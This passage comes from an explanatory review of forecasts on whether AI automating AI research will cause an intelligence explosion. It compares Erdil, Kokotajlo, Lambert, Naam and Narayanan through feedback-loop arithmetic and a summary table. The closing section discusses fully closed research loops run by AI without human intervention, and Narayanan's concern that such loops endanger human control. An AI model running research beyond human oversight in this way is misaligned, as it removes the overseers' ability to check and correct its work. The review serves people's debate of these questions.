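Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the earlier study of returns to research, is more sceptical. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a feedback loop over the next three years in which AI keeps improving software by many orders of magnitude, with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the outside world. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

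Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the returns to research on fixed hardware and how long those returns stay high. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once research is fully automated. Erdil does not rule this out, but he thinks there is too little evidence to call it likely. His median date for full automation is 2040.

The experiments that Ho and Whitfill recommend could help settle this disagreement. If teams of AI agents with a fixed supply of chips kept finding improvements at a steady or rising rate, Erdil's estimate would look too low. If their progress soon faded and recovered only when they got more chips, Kokotajlo's would look too high.

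### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development. But he thinks an intelligence explosion also needs a loop that AI can run by itself, improvements that lead to bigger improvements, and no build-up of friction. He expects friction to undermine all three, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem also adds loss and repetition.

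Loss reduces the surviving share in Burtsev's formula. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, losing more than a sixth of each gain would stop the acceleration. Repetition lowers λ, and if λ fell below 0.5 in this example, the acceleration would stop even with no loss.

Much of the friction Lambert describes is human and organisational. AI agents are good at improving one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, often relying on deep intuition. He attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of training a model after its initial training to the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. He also expects losses from the complexity of the organisations that build leading models.

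Lambert supports this with the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. His argument adds little, because the growth models already account for ideas getting harder to find. Patent counts cannot show whether the difficulty rises faster than AI labour can offset it.

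By October, Lambert expected faster automation of some research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI will be superhuman at engineering for large groups of chips within a few years. He also thinks AI could automate research into model designs and data selection in two to three years, at least for today's kind of model. He expects the cost of using AI to fall almost exponentially until software nears the limit of what the chips can do. Further gains would then depend on designing chips and models together, which takes longer. This pattern of rapid gains followed by slower ones resembles the growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

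Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This is hard to test without naming a measure. METR later found that the pace had doubled, which counts against a single straight line on the ECI but not against a one-off change to a steeper line. Stronger evidence against Lambert would be AI agents that improved a general-purpose model in many ways at once, without people combining the improvements, and made larger gains with each generation.

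### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He writes that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that AI may have to get better just to stop progress from slowing. He also thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest.

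If the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, an improvement worth 100 units leads to further gains of 20, 4, 0.8 and so on, for a total of 25. With a tenth, the total is about 11. AI would still help to improve AI, but each burst of progress would fade unless people kept adding chips and researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a stronger loop than Naam's estimate does. They put the gain at about 9% per ECI point and the threshold at 15%, so the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold, or about 3.5 times if experiments matter as much as labour. The 9% figure is based on a fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over 16 points. For the loop to be as weak as Naam says, that gain would have to be only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold. This comparison uses Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, which may not match Naam's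 method. His estimate is much easier to believe if staff greatly exaggerate how much AI helps them.

When Naam wrote in September, he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report about six weeks later weakens that part of his case, though a doubled pace does not prove that the loop sustains itself. Tadepalli's other explanation, extra computing power for experiments, is plausible because more productive researchers can make better use of it. In a model he cites, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with AI's help unchanged. He also notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026, although many people thought its internal models were weaker. This suggests that AI's help with research may not yet decide who leads.

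The best evidence against Naam's view would be progress that kept accelerating while computing power and staff grew no faster than before. He accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

### Who expects people to remain a bottleneck

Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel cites this as evidence that AI is already speeding up research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined Anthropic's chart and expects no sudden change even if AI takes over every task that people can specify. He thinks people will still do the essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks and will therefore remain a bottleneck.

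Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, but these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He also worries that researchers who all use similar AI models will have increasingly similar ideas. That would lower λ, whereas Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to duplicate less of each other's work than people do.

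| Forecaster | Forecast | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds | AI speeds them up more and more |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | They can choose to slow development |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI soon matches the best AI researchers |
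| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of a long software-only feedback loop within three years | Unnecessary once research is fully automated |
| Erdil | A 10–20% chance of the same event | Less important to his argument than chips and data |
| Lambert | Rapid progress, but not towards general superintelligence | Needed to make many ideas work together |
| Naam | No sudden explosion soon | His argument applies even to research without people |
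| Narayanan | No sudden change from automating tasks | A lasting bottleneck |

So someone can doubt an intelligence explosion without believing in a human-supervision ceiling. Naam's argument depends on how much progress research produces, so it could be right even if AI did all the research. Narayanan's could fail if AI learns to do the work between tasks, even if the returns to research are low. If a company let AI run whole research programmes for months without human intervention or a loss of quality, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan's view but little evidence against Naam's.

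Narayanan also considers the human bottleneck desirable because it helps people stay in control. In his view, people do not have to check every task as long as they have enough chances to oversee the process. He thinks a fully closed loop would endanger that control, and that regulating such loops would be more practical than limiting computing power.
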